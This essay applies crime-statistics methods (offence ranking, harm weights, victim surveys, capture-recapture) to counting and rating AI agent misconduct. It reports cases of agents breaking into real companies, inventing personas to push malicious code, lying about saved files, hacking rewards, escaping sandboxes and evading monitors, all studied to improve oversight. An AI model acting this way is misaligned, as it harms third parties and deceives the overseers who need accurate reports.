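Philp (2023), then the policing minister, said in *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, that officers would still log all the relevant offences inside the record of the principal crime. The other offences are lost when forces send their figures to the Home Office. In theory an analyst could recover them from police files, but Jacobs argues that the limitations of police IT systems add to the problem, and that nobody has an accurate number of victims reporting domestic abuse.

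### Weighting failures instead of ranking them

If every failure counts equally, common minor failures dominate the total. The FBI used to add its seven main offences into a single Crime Index, so a town with two murders had the same score as a town with two burglaries. It dropped the index in 2003. *Offenses Known and Clearances by Arrest* shows how such totals can mislead. San Francisco's total rose by about 50% over several years because thefts nearly doubled, while violent crime stayed fairly steady. Chicago's 653 murders in 2017 made up only 0.5% of its index crimes, so eliminating murder would barely have changed the total.

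A harm-weighted total counts serious offences more heavily. The best-known example, the Cambridge Crime Harm Index, weights each offence by the number of days in prison that English sentencing guidelines recommend as a starting point for a first-time offender. An analyst multiplies the number of offences of each type by that type's weight and adds up the results.

Suppose a tracker gives destructive action a weight of 10, bypassing a restriction 3, and a false statement 1. The 100 episodes score 639 (47 × 10 + 38 × 3 + 55 × 1). If the tracker keeps only the highest-weighted failure in each episode, the score is 569, or 11% lower. An unweighted total would fall by 29%, from 140 failures to 100. Keeping one failure per episode therefore lowers a weighted total by less than an unweighted one, as long as the omitted failures really are the minor ones.

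But the weighted score mostly measures destructive action, which supplies 470 of the 639 points. If false statements doubled, the score would rise by only 9%. Swapping the weights for destruction and falsehood would raise the score to 711, with only 47 points coming from destruction.

The Cambridge index can take its weights from sentencing guidelines, which were written for other purposes and can't be adjusted by the index's users to suit themselves. AI failures have no equivalent guidelines. A tracker could ask a panel of experts for weights, but it should then publish the unweighted count for each type of failure and show how the score changes under other reasonable weights. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a rising score means more misbehaviour overall or only more of the types the panel weighted most heavily.

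### Deriving the label from the full record

A single headline label is still useful for some purposes. Someone scanning a list of incidents needs a short description of each one, and an alert should start with whatever matters most. A chart showing each category's share of incidents needs categories that don't overlap. Researchers may also want to compare new incidents with an older dataset that has only one label per incident.

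None of these uses requires the tracker to record only one failure. While some police agencies sent full NIBRS records and others still sent monthly totals, the FBI needed figures in the old format for all of them. Its software therefore took the highest-ranked offence from each NIBRS incident and added any arson or human trafficking. The FBI published the procedure so that agencies could reproduce the results. The procedure also covers robberies with both a gun and a knife, which it counts as robberies with a firearm.

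Deriving the label this way lets the tracker's staff change how they rank failures. When the FBI adopted a broader definition of rape, its software produced totals under both the old and new definitions from the same NIBRS records. If the tracker's staff decided to rank deception above deletion, they could likewise relabel every past incident in minutes. They could also publish two labels for the same incident, one based on harm and the other on warning value. If they had recorded only the original label, they would have to read all the sources again.

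A derived label is also easier to correct. In one example from the English rules, a victim's phone is broken during an assault. The police record the assault, but if they later find they have enough evidence to charge the suspect only with the damage, they may have to add a second crime to the record. In a tracker with a full list of failures, staff would only have to mark the most serious failure as unfounded, and the software would relabel the episode with the next most serious one.

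The most serious allegation in an episode sometimes has the weakest evidence. A user might have logs proving that an agent deleted files but only suspect that it lied about it. The tracker should set a minimum standard of evidence for the headline label, so that an unsupported claim of deception doesn't displace a proven deletion.

The label should also show how many failure types it leaves out. For the fake-approval episode, a tracker that ranks by harm could print "Unauthorised deletion, plus three other failure types".

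## Estimating the episodes nobody recorded

Even perfect records cover only the episodes that reach the tracker. An episode reaches it only if somebody notices a failure, recognises it as one, and publishes it in a source the tracker monitors, with enough evidence to be accepted. If the missing episodes were like the recorded ones, the tracker's total would be too low but its percentages would still be right. Research on crime suggests that missing and recorded episodes usually differ, and compound episodes add a further bias.

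### How criminologists measured unreported crime

In the mid-1960s, a US presidential commission funded surveys that asked people whether they had been victims of crime. They described far more crime than the police had on record. Two of the researchers, Albert Biderman and Albert Reiss, argued in *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime* (1967) that surveys could reveal part of this unrecorded crime but could never produce a pure count of all crime. Every crime statistic depends on somebody deciding that an event was a crime. In a survey, the respondent and the interviewer make that decision instead of the police.

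The National Crime Victimization Survey grew out of those experiments. Each year, interviewers speak to more than 200,000 people in randomly chosen households. They interview each household every six months for three and a half years. They ask about concrete events, such as whether anyone has attacked or threatened the person, rather than only asking about crimes, because many people wouldn't think of a shove from a relative or a stolen bicycle as a crime. They also give examples of places and situations to jog people's memory. For each incident, they ask for details, including whether the police found out.

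Statisticians can use that last question to estimate how much crime the police know about. In the early 2020s, the police knew about fewer than half of violent crimes and roughly 30% of property crimes. The share was around three-quarters for vehicle thefts, a little over half for aggravated assaults, just over 40% for burglaries and only about a quarter for other thefts. People are more likely to call the police when the loss is large, when someone is hurt, or when an insurer wants a police report. But seriousness isn't the only influence, since in several recent years victims said the police knew about only a fifth to a quarter of rapes and sexual assaults.

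People report some types of crime more often than others, so police records distort the mix. Suppose a town has 100 vehicle thefts and 300 other thefts. If people report 75% of the vehicle thefts and 25% of the others, the police will record 75 of each. Vehicle theft will appear to make up half of all thefts when it makes up a quarter.

AI failures probably differ at least as much. A user whose database disappears will soon notice and may well complain, but one whose agent falsely claims to have run some tests may never find out.

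### Why compound episodes are easier to notice

An episode with several failures gives people several chances to notice it. Suppose people notice each failure with probability d, independently of the others, and that noticing any one of them is enough to put the episode in a tracker. The chance that nobody notices any of the k failures in an episode is (1 − d)^k, so:

chance that the episode enters the tracker = 1 − (1 − d)^k

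Take 1,000 episodes, of which 900 have one failure and 100 have three, and let d be 0.1.

| | Episodes with one failure | Episodes with three failures | Share with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Chance of entering the tracker | 10% | 27.1% | |
| Number recorded | 90 | About 27 | 23% |
| Weight (1 / chance) | 10 | 3.69 | |
| Corrected number | 900 | About 100 | 10% |

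Compound episodes make up 10% of all episodes but 23% of the recorded ones. The correction in the last two rows weights each recorded episode by 1 divided by its chance of entering the tracker. Each recorded episode with one failure then counts as ten episodes, and each one with three failures counts as 3.69.

The bias is worst when people notice very few failures. As d approaches zero, the recorded share of compound episodes approaches 25%, because an episode with three failures is then three times as likely to enter the tracker as an episode with one. If people noticed half of all failures, the share would be 16%.

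Some lists also go through a second selection that favours compound episodes. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations, but its list of incidents includes only the ones it considered most interesting. Cases with both overreach and deception are probably more interesting than cases with only one. This is another reason to think that 25 out of 44 is too high a share for agent misconduct in general.

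The calculation also assumes that once somebody notices one failure in an episode, the tracker records the rest. If the tracker lists only the failures that people noticed independently, about 24 of the 27 compound episodes will have a single failure on record, and compound episodes will appear to make up about 2% of the total instead of 23%. Without further investigation, a tracker can therefore badly undercount compound episodes, even though they are more likely to be reported than episodes with a single failure.

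In practice, nobody knows d. A tracker that investigates its cases could try to estimate it by recording how each failure was found. Among episodes with three failures, the number in which people independently noticed exactly two, divided by the number in which they noticed exactly one, should be about d/(1 − d). In the example, that's 2.7 divided by 24.3, or 0.11, which gives the correct d of 0.1. But an estimate based on about three episodes would be very rough. People who find one failure also tend to look for others, which would make d seem higher than it is.

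### When an agent hides what it did

In the formula, a lie counts as one more failure that somebody might notice. But a successful lie also makes the other failures harder to notice, which can reverse the bias.

Suppose each compound episode in the example includes a lie that reduces the chance of noticing any one of its failures from 10% to 2%. The tracker will then record only about six of the 100 compound episodes and the same 90 simple ones. Compound episodes will make up 6% of the records, less than their true share of 10%. The effect of the lie cancels the effect of having several failures to notice when the chance of noticing each failure falls to about 3.5%. The bias therefore reverses only if concealment hides more than roughly two-thirds of the failures people would otherwise notice.

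Correcting the figures with the old weights would make them worse. An analyst who didn't know about the concealment would multiply the six episodes by 3.69 and get about 22, or about 2% of the corrected total, instead of 100. The right weight is 17, but calculating it requires knowing how often the lies work. If they always work, no weight can correct the count, because there are no recorded episodes to multiply.

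Public trackers include only the deceptions that somebody discovered. In one of Shaffer Shane and colleagues' cases, an agent pretended for seven hours to be a different AI model and then confessed. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 told a user that it had saved files to disk, and confirmed this twice when asked to check. The files existed only in the model's working memory and were lost when the software compressed that memory. There might have been no report if the user had never needed the files again.

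OpenAI has more direct evidence that users miss some failures. It found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. AI judges reviewed these conversations and found problems that users had described, problems suggested by subtle changes in tone, and some that users apparently couldn't notice. Looking for unhappy users is a sensible way to find failures, but it works poorly for successful deception because a user who believes the lie has no reason to be unhappy.

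### What trackers say about their own gaps

Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched only X, where technology professionals and AI enthusiasts are over-represented. They expect this to give too much weight to coding agents and too little to consumer chatbots and to AI in healthcare, education and government. Even on X, confidentiality may stop developers from sharing what happened at work, and less technical users may not realise they have seen anything unusual. They write that the true rate of scheming-related behaviour is "almost certainly higher" than their data suggest, but nobody can tell by how much without the companies' internal monitoring data.

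Their scoring adds another filter. A post that describes misbehaviour but includes no screenshot, transcript or link should score only two out of nine, and only posts that score at least five are counted. This is a reasonable defence against invented stories, but it favours failures that are easy to capture in a screenshot. The method also can't find some behaviours at all. The search turned up no cases of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, because the behaviour is specific to testing, so the zero in their table doesn't measure how often it happens.

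Kumar and colleagues show how strongly the mix of cases in the Agent Incident Registry depends on who publishes them. Each record includes how the event became public.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack outside a test | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported by a researcher or company | 199 | 2 |
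| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action, 81 (24%) involved real harm. To see how much this figure depends on particular sources, Kumar and colleagues grouped the records by website. They then drew websites at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the share each time. The resulting range was 15% to 38%. One security research site had supplied 75 of the records, none of which involved real harm. Without that site, the share would have been 31%.

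So the 24% partly reflects how much one researcher published. The range of 15% to 38% doesn't account for undisclosed events, because resampling uses only sources already in the Registry. Kumar and colleagues give no failure rates because public sources seldom mention safeguards that worked, and they note that NASA's aviation reports have the same limit. They also cite a public database of security breaches, whose maintainers warn that legal requirements skew which cases become known.

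Companies that report on their own models give similar warnings. Lemieux and Abouzeid quote OpenAI's statement from September 2026 that its reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs". They also list several known gaps in the public record. In the training runs behind two of OpenAI's reported cases, its monitors covered only 20% of the samples. Anthropic's first scan of its evaluations missed one of four incidents. The research organisation Transluce searched public records of web activity and moved the date of the agents' earliest known activity from May 2026 back to March, and possibly to November 2025. People found each of these gaps by looking again, which suggests that further searches would find more.

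### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method can estimate how many incidents two trackers have both missed. If one tracker has a incidents, the other has b, and m appear in both, then:

estimated total = (a × b) / m

For example, suppose tracker A has 200 incidents, tracker B has 100, and they share 20. Tracker A therefore recorded 20% of tracker B's incidents. If B's incidents are typical of all incidents, A recorded 20% of the total, so the total is 1,000. Together the trackers have 280 different incidents, which leaves 720 that neither recorded.

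Wang and colleagues collected 979 records that might concern AI agents from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. Removing 29 duplicates left 641 from AIAAIC and 309 from the AI Incident Database. The formula gives a total of about 7,100 to 7,500 incidents, depending on which database the duplicates are added back to. The two databases together would have recorded about 13% of them.

That estimate isn't reliable. Among incidents with "agent" in the title, the two databases had 20 and 16, with six in common. The formula then gives a total of 53, which would mean the databases together recorded more than half of them. An overlap of six is small, but the gap between the two estimates is too large to ignore.

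Wang and colleagues took their list of agent products from AIAAIC's records, so their search could have found an incident in AIAAIC but missed the same incident in the other database. Differently worded titles and descriptions could also have hidden duplicates. Missed duplicates make m too small and the estimate too large. If there were 58 duplicates instead of 29, the estimated total would be half as big. Wang and colleagues later excluded 255 of the remaining 950 records, and many of those 255 didn't involve an agent, so even an accurate total would include many irrelevant cases.

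The formula's most important assumption is that appearing on one list doesn't make an episode more likely to appear on the other. Trackers that share sources violate it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 episodes make the news, and two trackers each pick up a random half of those 200 and none of the rest. Each lists 100 episodes, and about 50 are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 200, the number of episodes that made the news, and misses the other 800.

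AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database both rely heavily on news stories, so they tend to record the same incidents. This pushes their estimate down, while missed duplicates push it up, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Some pairs of trackers are even less suitable because one takes cases from the other. Comparing the MIT tracker with the AI Incident Database, for example, would just give the size of the AI Incident Database. Trackers that specialise in different kinds of failure share few incidents even if each covers its own speciality well, so the formula gives a total that is too high.

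Compound episodes can bias the estimate even when two trackers have separate sources. Suppose two trackers each record 90 simple and 27 compound episodes from the earlier example, without concealment. On average, they share nine simple episodes and about seven compound ones. The formula then gives a total of about 840 instead of 1,000, because compound episodes are easier for both trackers to find, which makes their coverage look better than it is. Applying the formula separately to each kind gives the correct totals of 900 and 100, but only if both trackers recorded the number of failures correctly.

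With three or more lists, statisticians can allow for some of the links between them. But they still have to assume something about the episodes on none of the lists, which are likely to include an agent's successful deceptions. Kumar and colleagues say of their own merged records that duplicates can't be used to tell how many events nobody disclosed.

### Random samples of company logs

The crime survey avoids these problems by starting with a random sample of people instead of complaints. An AI company can similarly draw a random sample of conversations and check each one for failures, whether or not anybody complained.

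OpenAI has done this on a large scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They mainly wanted to predict how a new model would behave by having it write the next response in conversations from an older model. To check the predictions, they also measured how the new model behaved after release. A language model graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of tools.

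One of these was "calculator hacking", in which a model pointlessly uses its search tool as a calculator. It's a form of reward hacking, or exploiting how a model is scored in training. After GPT-5.4 was released, the graders found it in about 35 of every 100,000 responses. Few users would notice it and fewer would post about it, so a public tracker might never record a case. The simulation had predicted fewer than two cases per 100,000, which is a good reason to sample real conversations as well as simulated ones.

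The sample still has large gaps. Williams and colleagues left out ChatGPT Enterprise customers, developers using OpenAI's models through its API, and everyone using Codex, its coding agent. They also left out conversations with attached files and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The sample is therefore missing much of the work in which an agent could delete files or misuse a password. Because the graders labelled only the final response in each conversation, they couldn't connect a wrong act in one response with a lie about it in a later one. To count compound episodes, a company would need to sample whole tasks, including everything the agent did between messages.

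The sample also has to be large, because many failures are rare. Sheahan and Carroll note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) that if a failure happens in 0.003% of conversations, a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one case. This is the detection formula again, with d = 0.00003 and k = 100,000. A single case proves that the failure exists, but measuring how often it happens, or how often it occurs with another failure, takes many more cases.

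The grader's errors matter more when failures are rare. If 30 of 100,000 conversations contain a real failure and the grader wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others, it will produce about 100 false alarms, more than three times the number of real failures. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a flag as a sign that somebody needs to review the agent's actions, and warns that the monitoring can miss problems. People therefore have to check some of the conversations the grader passed as well as those it flagged.

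Outsiders can't usually draw such samples because conversations are private. Sheahan and Carroll tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. They had five OpenAI models write new final responses to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in roughly 200,000 or more real conversations per model. In 95% of comparisons, the predicted rate was within a factor of about 11 of the real one, which is accurate enough to distinguish very rare failures from common ones. But for the six types of failure most closely connected with agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat's conversations are mostly short, so it contains few of the long tasks in which compound episodes are most likely.

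### Surveys of users

A survey of users could estimate how many noticed a failure or told anybody about it, which logs of the AI system's actions can't show. It would need a random sample of people who use AI agents, since volunteers from an online forum would be more likely to have a failure to report. Like the crime survey, it should cover concrete events in a fixed period, such as an agent deleting or changing something without permission, or claiming to have finished work that it hadn't done. For each event, it should record whether the person told the company, posted about it publicly or kept it to themselves.

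The answers would provide weights for correcting public counts. Suppose a tracker based on public posts lists 40 deletions and ten false statements, so deletions look four times as common. If the survey showed that users post about one in 50 of the deletions they notice but only one in 500 of the false statements, the corrected figures would be 2,000 deletions and 5,000 false statements.

A survey of AI users would still miss whatever they failed to notice, including successful deception. The American crime survey has a similar gap, since it doesn't measure murder because it can't interview the victims. Heavy users might also be unable to tell dozens of similar failures apart, as happens with victims of repeated crime.

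Some of the people harmed aren't users of the AI system. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's Kiro agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours, cutting off people who had never dealt with the agent. A survey of the general public could reach them, but they might not know that an AI system was responsible.

Combining the two methods would be better than using either alone. A company could take a random sample of tasks, have reviewers look for failures in the logs, and ask the users involved what they had noticed and whom they had told. This would measure d separately for each type of failure, and comparing episodes with and without a lie would show by how much concealment lowers d. Crime researchers did something similar in the early 1970s, when they surveyed people who had reported crimes to the police to see whether they would mention those crimes. Many left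 out assaults by people they knew, which gave the researchers a measure of what the survey was missing.

### Tens of thousands of incidents inside the companies

In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months. Unnamed sources told Mills that these included bypassing safeguards, escaping from sandboxes (closed test environments) and trying to avoid monitors. Many of the incidents weren't public, and the total could still grow.

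By late August, the Loss of Control Observatory had logged 1,664 incidents for 2026. The companies' figure is more than ten times as large, but the ratio doesn't measure how many episodes went unrecorded, because the two counts cover different things. The companies' total includes internal tests, some of them designed to provoke misbehaviour, whereas CLTR's 2026 paper tried to exclude experiments. The companies also count failed attempts, and most of their incidents aren't known to have caused harm outside the companies.

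The amount of testing could explain much of the total. Mills' sources said companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. In one set of tests where escaping the sandbox was the only way to complete the task, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

The companies' counting unit is also unclear. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Under the boundary rule proposed earlier, that attack is part of one incident. If the companies count each agent or run separately, 30 attacks of that size would add up to 21,000 incidents. The number of distinct episodes could be anywhere from a few dozen to tens of thousands.

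Even so, if the sources are right, the companies know about many episodes that no public tracker has recorded. The companies' own lists are incomplete too. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI has said that reviewing its "petabytes of agent activity logs" will take months.

The companies' total would be much more useful if they also published how many of the incidents happened in ordinary use, how many distinct episodes those represent, and how many of the episodes were already in a public tracker. For example, if 50 out of 1,000 episodes were, public trackers would have found 5% of the episodes the companies know about. Separate figures for simple and compound episodes would show which kind the public counts are more likely to miss.

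## Turning counts into a rate of misalignment

A rate of misalignment is the count of misbehaviour divided by the number of occasions on which an agent could have misbehaved. Both numbers have to use the same unit, which is easy to get wrong when one episode involves several failures, especially if the published total is a number of acts and the only available denominator is a number of runs.

### One set of tests, three rates

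The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published figures in 2026 that show the difference. In a hacking exercise it ran in July, agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

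AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet across ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

| Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 122 | 8.2% of runs | How often a run went wrong |
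| 19 / 122 | 15.6 actions per 100 runs | How many unsanctioned actions there were for the amount of testing |
| 19 / 10 | 1.9 actions per affected run | How many such actions a bad run contained |

All three are correct, but it would be wrong to say that agents misbehaved in 15.6% of runs, which is nearly double the true share.

With only ten affected runs, the 8.2% is a rough estimate. The Wilson method, which works better than the usual textbook formula when few runs go wrong, gives a 95% interval:

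interval = (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 10/122, n is 122 and z is 1.96, so the interval runs from about 4.5% to 14.4%.

The figure also depends on which models AISI tested most. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten affected runs involved its model Claude Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Affected runs | 95% interval | Actions |
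|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 11% to 35% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 0.5% to 15% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8% | 0 |

If every model had counted equally, the average would have been 3.4% instead of 8.2%. Neither figure describes AI agents in general, so the separate rates are more useful to readers.

### Why the 19 actions aren't independent

An interval like the one above assumes that the observations are independent, and the 19 actions clearly weren't. AISI writes that they "were not separate incidents" and that most came from one agent's sustained activity.

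Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram of that activity from AISI's technical paper. In a run of about 34 hours, the agent proposed the harmful code, wrote to the project's maintainers under invented names, left a misleading message for other AI systems and used a second account to defend the first. All were attempts to get the same code accepted. Once the agent had started, further wrong acts were much more likely than in a fresh run.

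Treating the actions as independent would give the average of 15.6 per 100 runs a rough 95% interval of 9 to 23, which is too narrow. An analyst should treat each run as one observation and base the interval on how much the number of actions varies between runs. The totals don't show how Mythos 5's 17 actions were spread over its nine affected runs. If they were spread as evenly as possible, the interval would be about 6 to 25. At the other extreme, if one run had nine actions and the other eight had one each, it would be about 0 to 31. AISI's description suggests that the actual spread was closer to the uneven case.

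Counting runs removes most of this problem, but the runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these. Some runs also shared a faulty prompt, which led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going outside the permitted scope. The uncertainty about the 8.2% is therefore larger than the interval of 4.5% to 14.4%.

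Under the boundary rule proposed earlier, two runs belong to the same incident if the agent in one used what the agent in the other had left behind. The ten runs therefore make up fewer than ten incidents, and a tracker would need AISI's logs to count them. An analyst with those logs could group linked runs and resample whole groups, much as Kumar and colleagues resampled websites.

### Choosing the denominator

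The choice of denominator can greatly change a rate. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) uses as its denominator the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Its three incidents came from six of those runs, or about 4.3 in every 100,000.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that this review had missed, and then searched about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic reports that this larger search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about 1.5 runs per 100 million transcripts. This apparent rate was almost 3,000 times lower than the review's, even though it included one more incident.

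The new denominator included training exercises, tests unrelated to hacking and sub-agent logs. In many of these, Claude had no chance to break into anybody's systems. Because sub-agents are logged separately, a transcript also isn't always a whole run.

The best denominator is the number of times the failure could have happened. For these incidents, that would be the number of hacking exercises connected to the internet by mistake, which may be small. Lemieux and Abouzeid found a usable denominator of this kind for only one of the cases they studied, the AISI tests.

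A denominator can also be misleading because its unit is too small. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is one output from the model, and an agent may produce thousands of them during a task. Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions in the most serious of Anthropic's four incidents. If each action were a completion, and one in 10,000 went wrong independently, the share of runs that long with at least one failure would be:

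1 − 0.9999^1880 = about 17%

The real share would probably be lower because failures cluster within runs. Still, a failure rate that seems negligible per completion could be worrying per task.

### Why scheming needs a joint count

Calculating a rate of scheming requires the number of episodes that involve both misalignment and covertness. A tracker that publishes only a separate total for each doesn't provide that number.

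If a of n episodes involve one failure and b involve another, the number involving both is at most the smaller of a and b, and at least a + b − n, or zero if that is negative. In the invented set of 100 episodes used earlier, 47 involved a destructive action and 55 a false statement, so anywhere from 2 to 47 could have involved both. The full table shows that 17 did.

If the tracker had reported that 15 of the 100 episodes involved neither failure, readers could have worked out that 85 involved at least one, and so that 47 + 55 − 85 = 17 involved both. Multiplying the shares, which assumes that the two failures are unrelated, gives 47% of 55, or about 26, which is over 50% too high.

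A joint count also allows more useful rates. In the example, the agent made a false statement in 17 of the 47 episodes with a destructive action (36%), and took a destructive action in 17 of the 55 episodes with a false statement (31%). Someone who wants to know how often agents are dishonest in episodes where they cause damage needs the 36% figure. That figure still isn't a rate of scheming unless the record shows that the false statement concealed the damage.

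Among the counts described so far, METR's list comes closest to a joint table, with 25 of its 44 cases involving both overreach and deception. Shaffer Shane and colleagues rate both misalignment and covertness, but their headline figure of 698 is for "scheming-related" incidents. By their definition, these also include incidents with only one of the two, so it would be a mistake to report that they found 698 cases of scheming.

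Their list of covert behaviours is also broad. It includes "situational awareness", such as a model recognising that it is being tested, which isn't the same as hiding something. A tracker that counted this as covertness could make an open mistake during a test look like scheming.

### Malfunction, faulty set-up or misalignment

An agent may do something wrong because it malfunctions, because somebody set up its task badly, or because it is inclined to do things its developer wouldn't want. By the broad definition used here, any conduct that differs from what the developer intended is misalignment, whatever the cause. But most people who ask for a rate of misalignment want to know how often the model's own tendencies cause the misconduct. Answering them requires a judgement about causes, and that judgement can change even after the facts are settled.

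This happened with Anthropic's four incidents. In each, Claude had to find a piece of secret information in a fictional hacking exercise. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The same outside company had built all four exercises.

| Model | Runs | What it did | How its written reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|---|
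| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Broke into a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published the malicious package that 15 systems installed | Simulated |
| An internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped | Simulated, and later real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into a third party's systems after trying to abandon the task | Part of the exercise |

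On 30 July 2026, Anthropic called the three incidents it then knew about "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. The models had been told they were offline, and Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to treat what they found as a simulation.

By 31 August the explanation had become more mixed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an operational security failure and two alignment issues. On 9 September, Anthropic explained those issues in detail. One was biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The other was recklessness, in which they persisted with the task even when this could cause harm.

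Anthropic changed its mind partly because of experiments on the transcripts. Researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 each result that the model had received from the systems it contacted, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system, but during the incident Mythos 5 had clearly treated only about 1% that way.

The researchers also edited the transcript and let Mythos 5 continue. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge the possibility, but didn't clearly change its behaviour. It abandoned its original plan only when told unambiguously that it was dealing with a live system, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

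Opus 4.7, by contrast, already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference. But when the researchers added a notice that access wasn't permitted, the share of replays in which it acted against the company fell from about 69% to 23%. This suggests that Opus 4.7 was careless about permission, while Mythos 5 tended to explain away inconvenient evidence.

These experiments are limited because each replay started partway through a transcript, so the model could have been continuing a pattern already there. Anthropic also used language models to grade many of the answers, and it has done only a preliminary review of the Opus 4.6 incident.

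The new explanation only partly replaced the old one, since Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet. The configuration error made the break-ins possible, and the models' tendencies affected what they did with the opportunity. A tracker should therefore allow more than one cause for each failure and record who proposed it, when, and with how much confidence. Lemieux and Abouzeid similarly rate their confidence that Claude performed the actions in these incidents as high, but their confidence in the explanation as medium.

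A tracker that allowed only one cause would have recorded no misalignment incidents in July. In September it would have had to revise that count to three, or four if it accepted the preliminary assessment of Opus 4.6. Counted in runs, the total would have gone from zero to six or seven.

How many of the four incidents count as scheming depends on the definition. Anthropic says that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in any of them, which suggests that none was scheming. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues also count "unfaithful reasoning", where a model's written reasoning differs from its real reasoning, as covert behaviour. By that standard, one of the four is unclear, because Anthropic found weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements sometimes didn't match its internal state.

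### What to do with unclear cases

Suppose a company finds 60 episodes in 1,000 runs, at most one per run. It attributes 20 to misalignment and 15 to malfunctions or faulty set-ups, and can't explain the other 25. The company can handle those 25 in three ways.

| Treatment of the 25 unclear cases | Misaligned share of episodes | Rate per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Count none as misalignment | 20 of 60 (33%) | 20 |
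| Count all as misalignment | 45 of 60 (75%) | 45 |
| Leave them out | 20 of 35 (57%) | Can't be calculated without an assumption |

The 57% leaves out the unclear cases, so it applies to all 60 episodes only if those cases resemble the clear ones, which they probably don't. A faulty prompt is easy to spot once somebody looks, while Anthropic took weeks to conclude that its models' reasoning had been biased. Misaligned episodes may therefore be more common among the unclear cases than among the clear ones. The company should publish 20 and 45 as the lower and upper limits on the number of misaligned episodes, and can add a best guess if it explains its reasoning.

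An analyst who excludes faulty tests from the numerator must also exclude them from the denominator. Suppose 40 of AISI's 122 runs had a faulty prompt, including six of the ten affected runs. (AISI's report gives neither the 40 nor the six.) Removing the six from the numerator alone would give 4 out of 122, or 3.3%. Excluding all 40 faulty runs from the calculation would give 4 out of 82, or 4.9%. The rate in the faulty runs would be 6 out of 40, or 15%.

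That separate figure is worth publishing because a faulty prompt doesn't excuse everything an agent does. People will also give agents impossible tasks in ordinary use, and a well-behaved agent would say that it was stuck. AISI also notes that the faulty prompts don't fully explain the conduct, since agents in some runs acted the same way even when they had the instructions they needed.

The rate also depends on how serious an act has to be before it counts. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for cases about as severe as the known ones. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder conduct, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing a restriction on data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe and says they had minimal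 effects. Including them would raise the number of incidents without any change in what Claude did, so a published rate needs a stated minimum severity.

### Test rates and field counts

Field counts, such as the Loss of Control Observatory's 306 incidents in July, come from ordinary use and have no denominator. Researchers can calculate a rate from tests because they know how many runs they started, but that rate varies greatly with the test. The figures below are all for Claude Mythos 5.

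When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported results from a test that used deliberately weakened sandboxes. Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) reports that the new model was less likely to escape. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

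| Test | What counted as a failure | Rate for Mythos 5 | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated hacking exercise with no permitted solution | At least one severely harmful action | 82% of runs | Anthropic |
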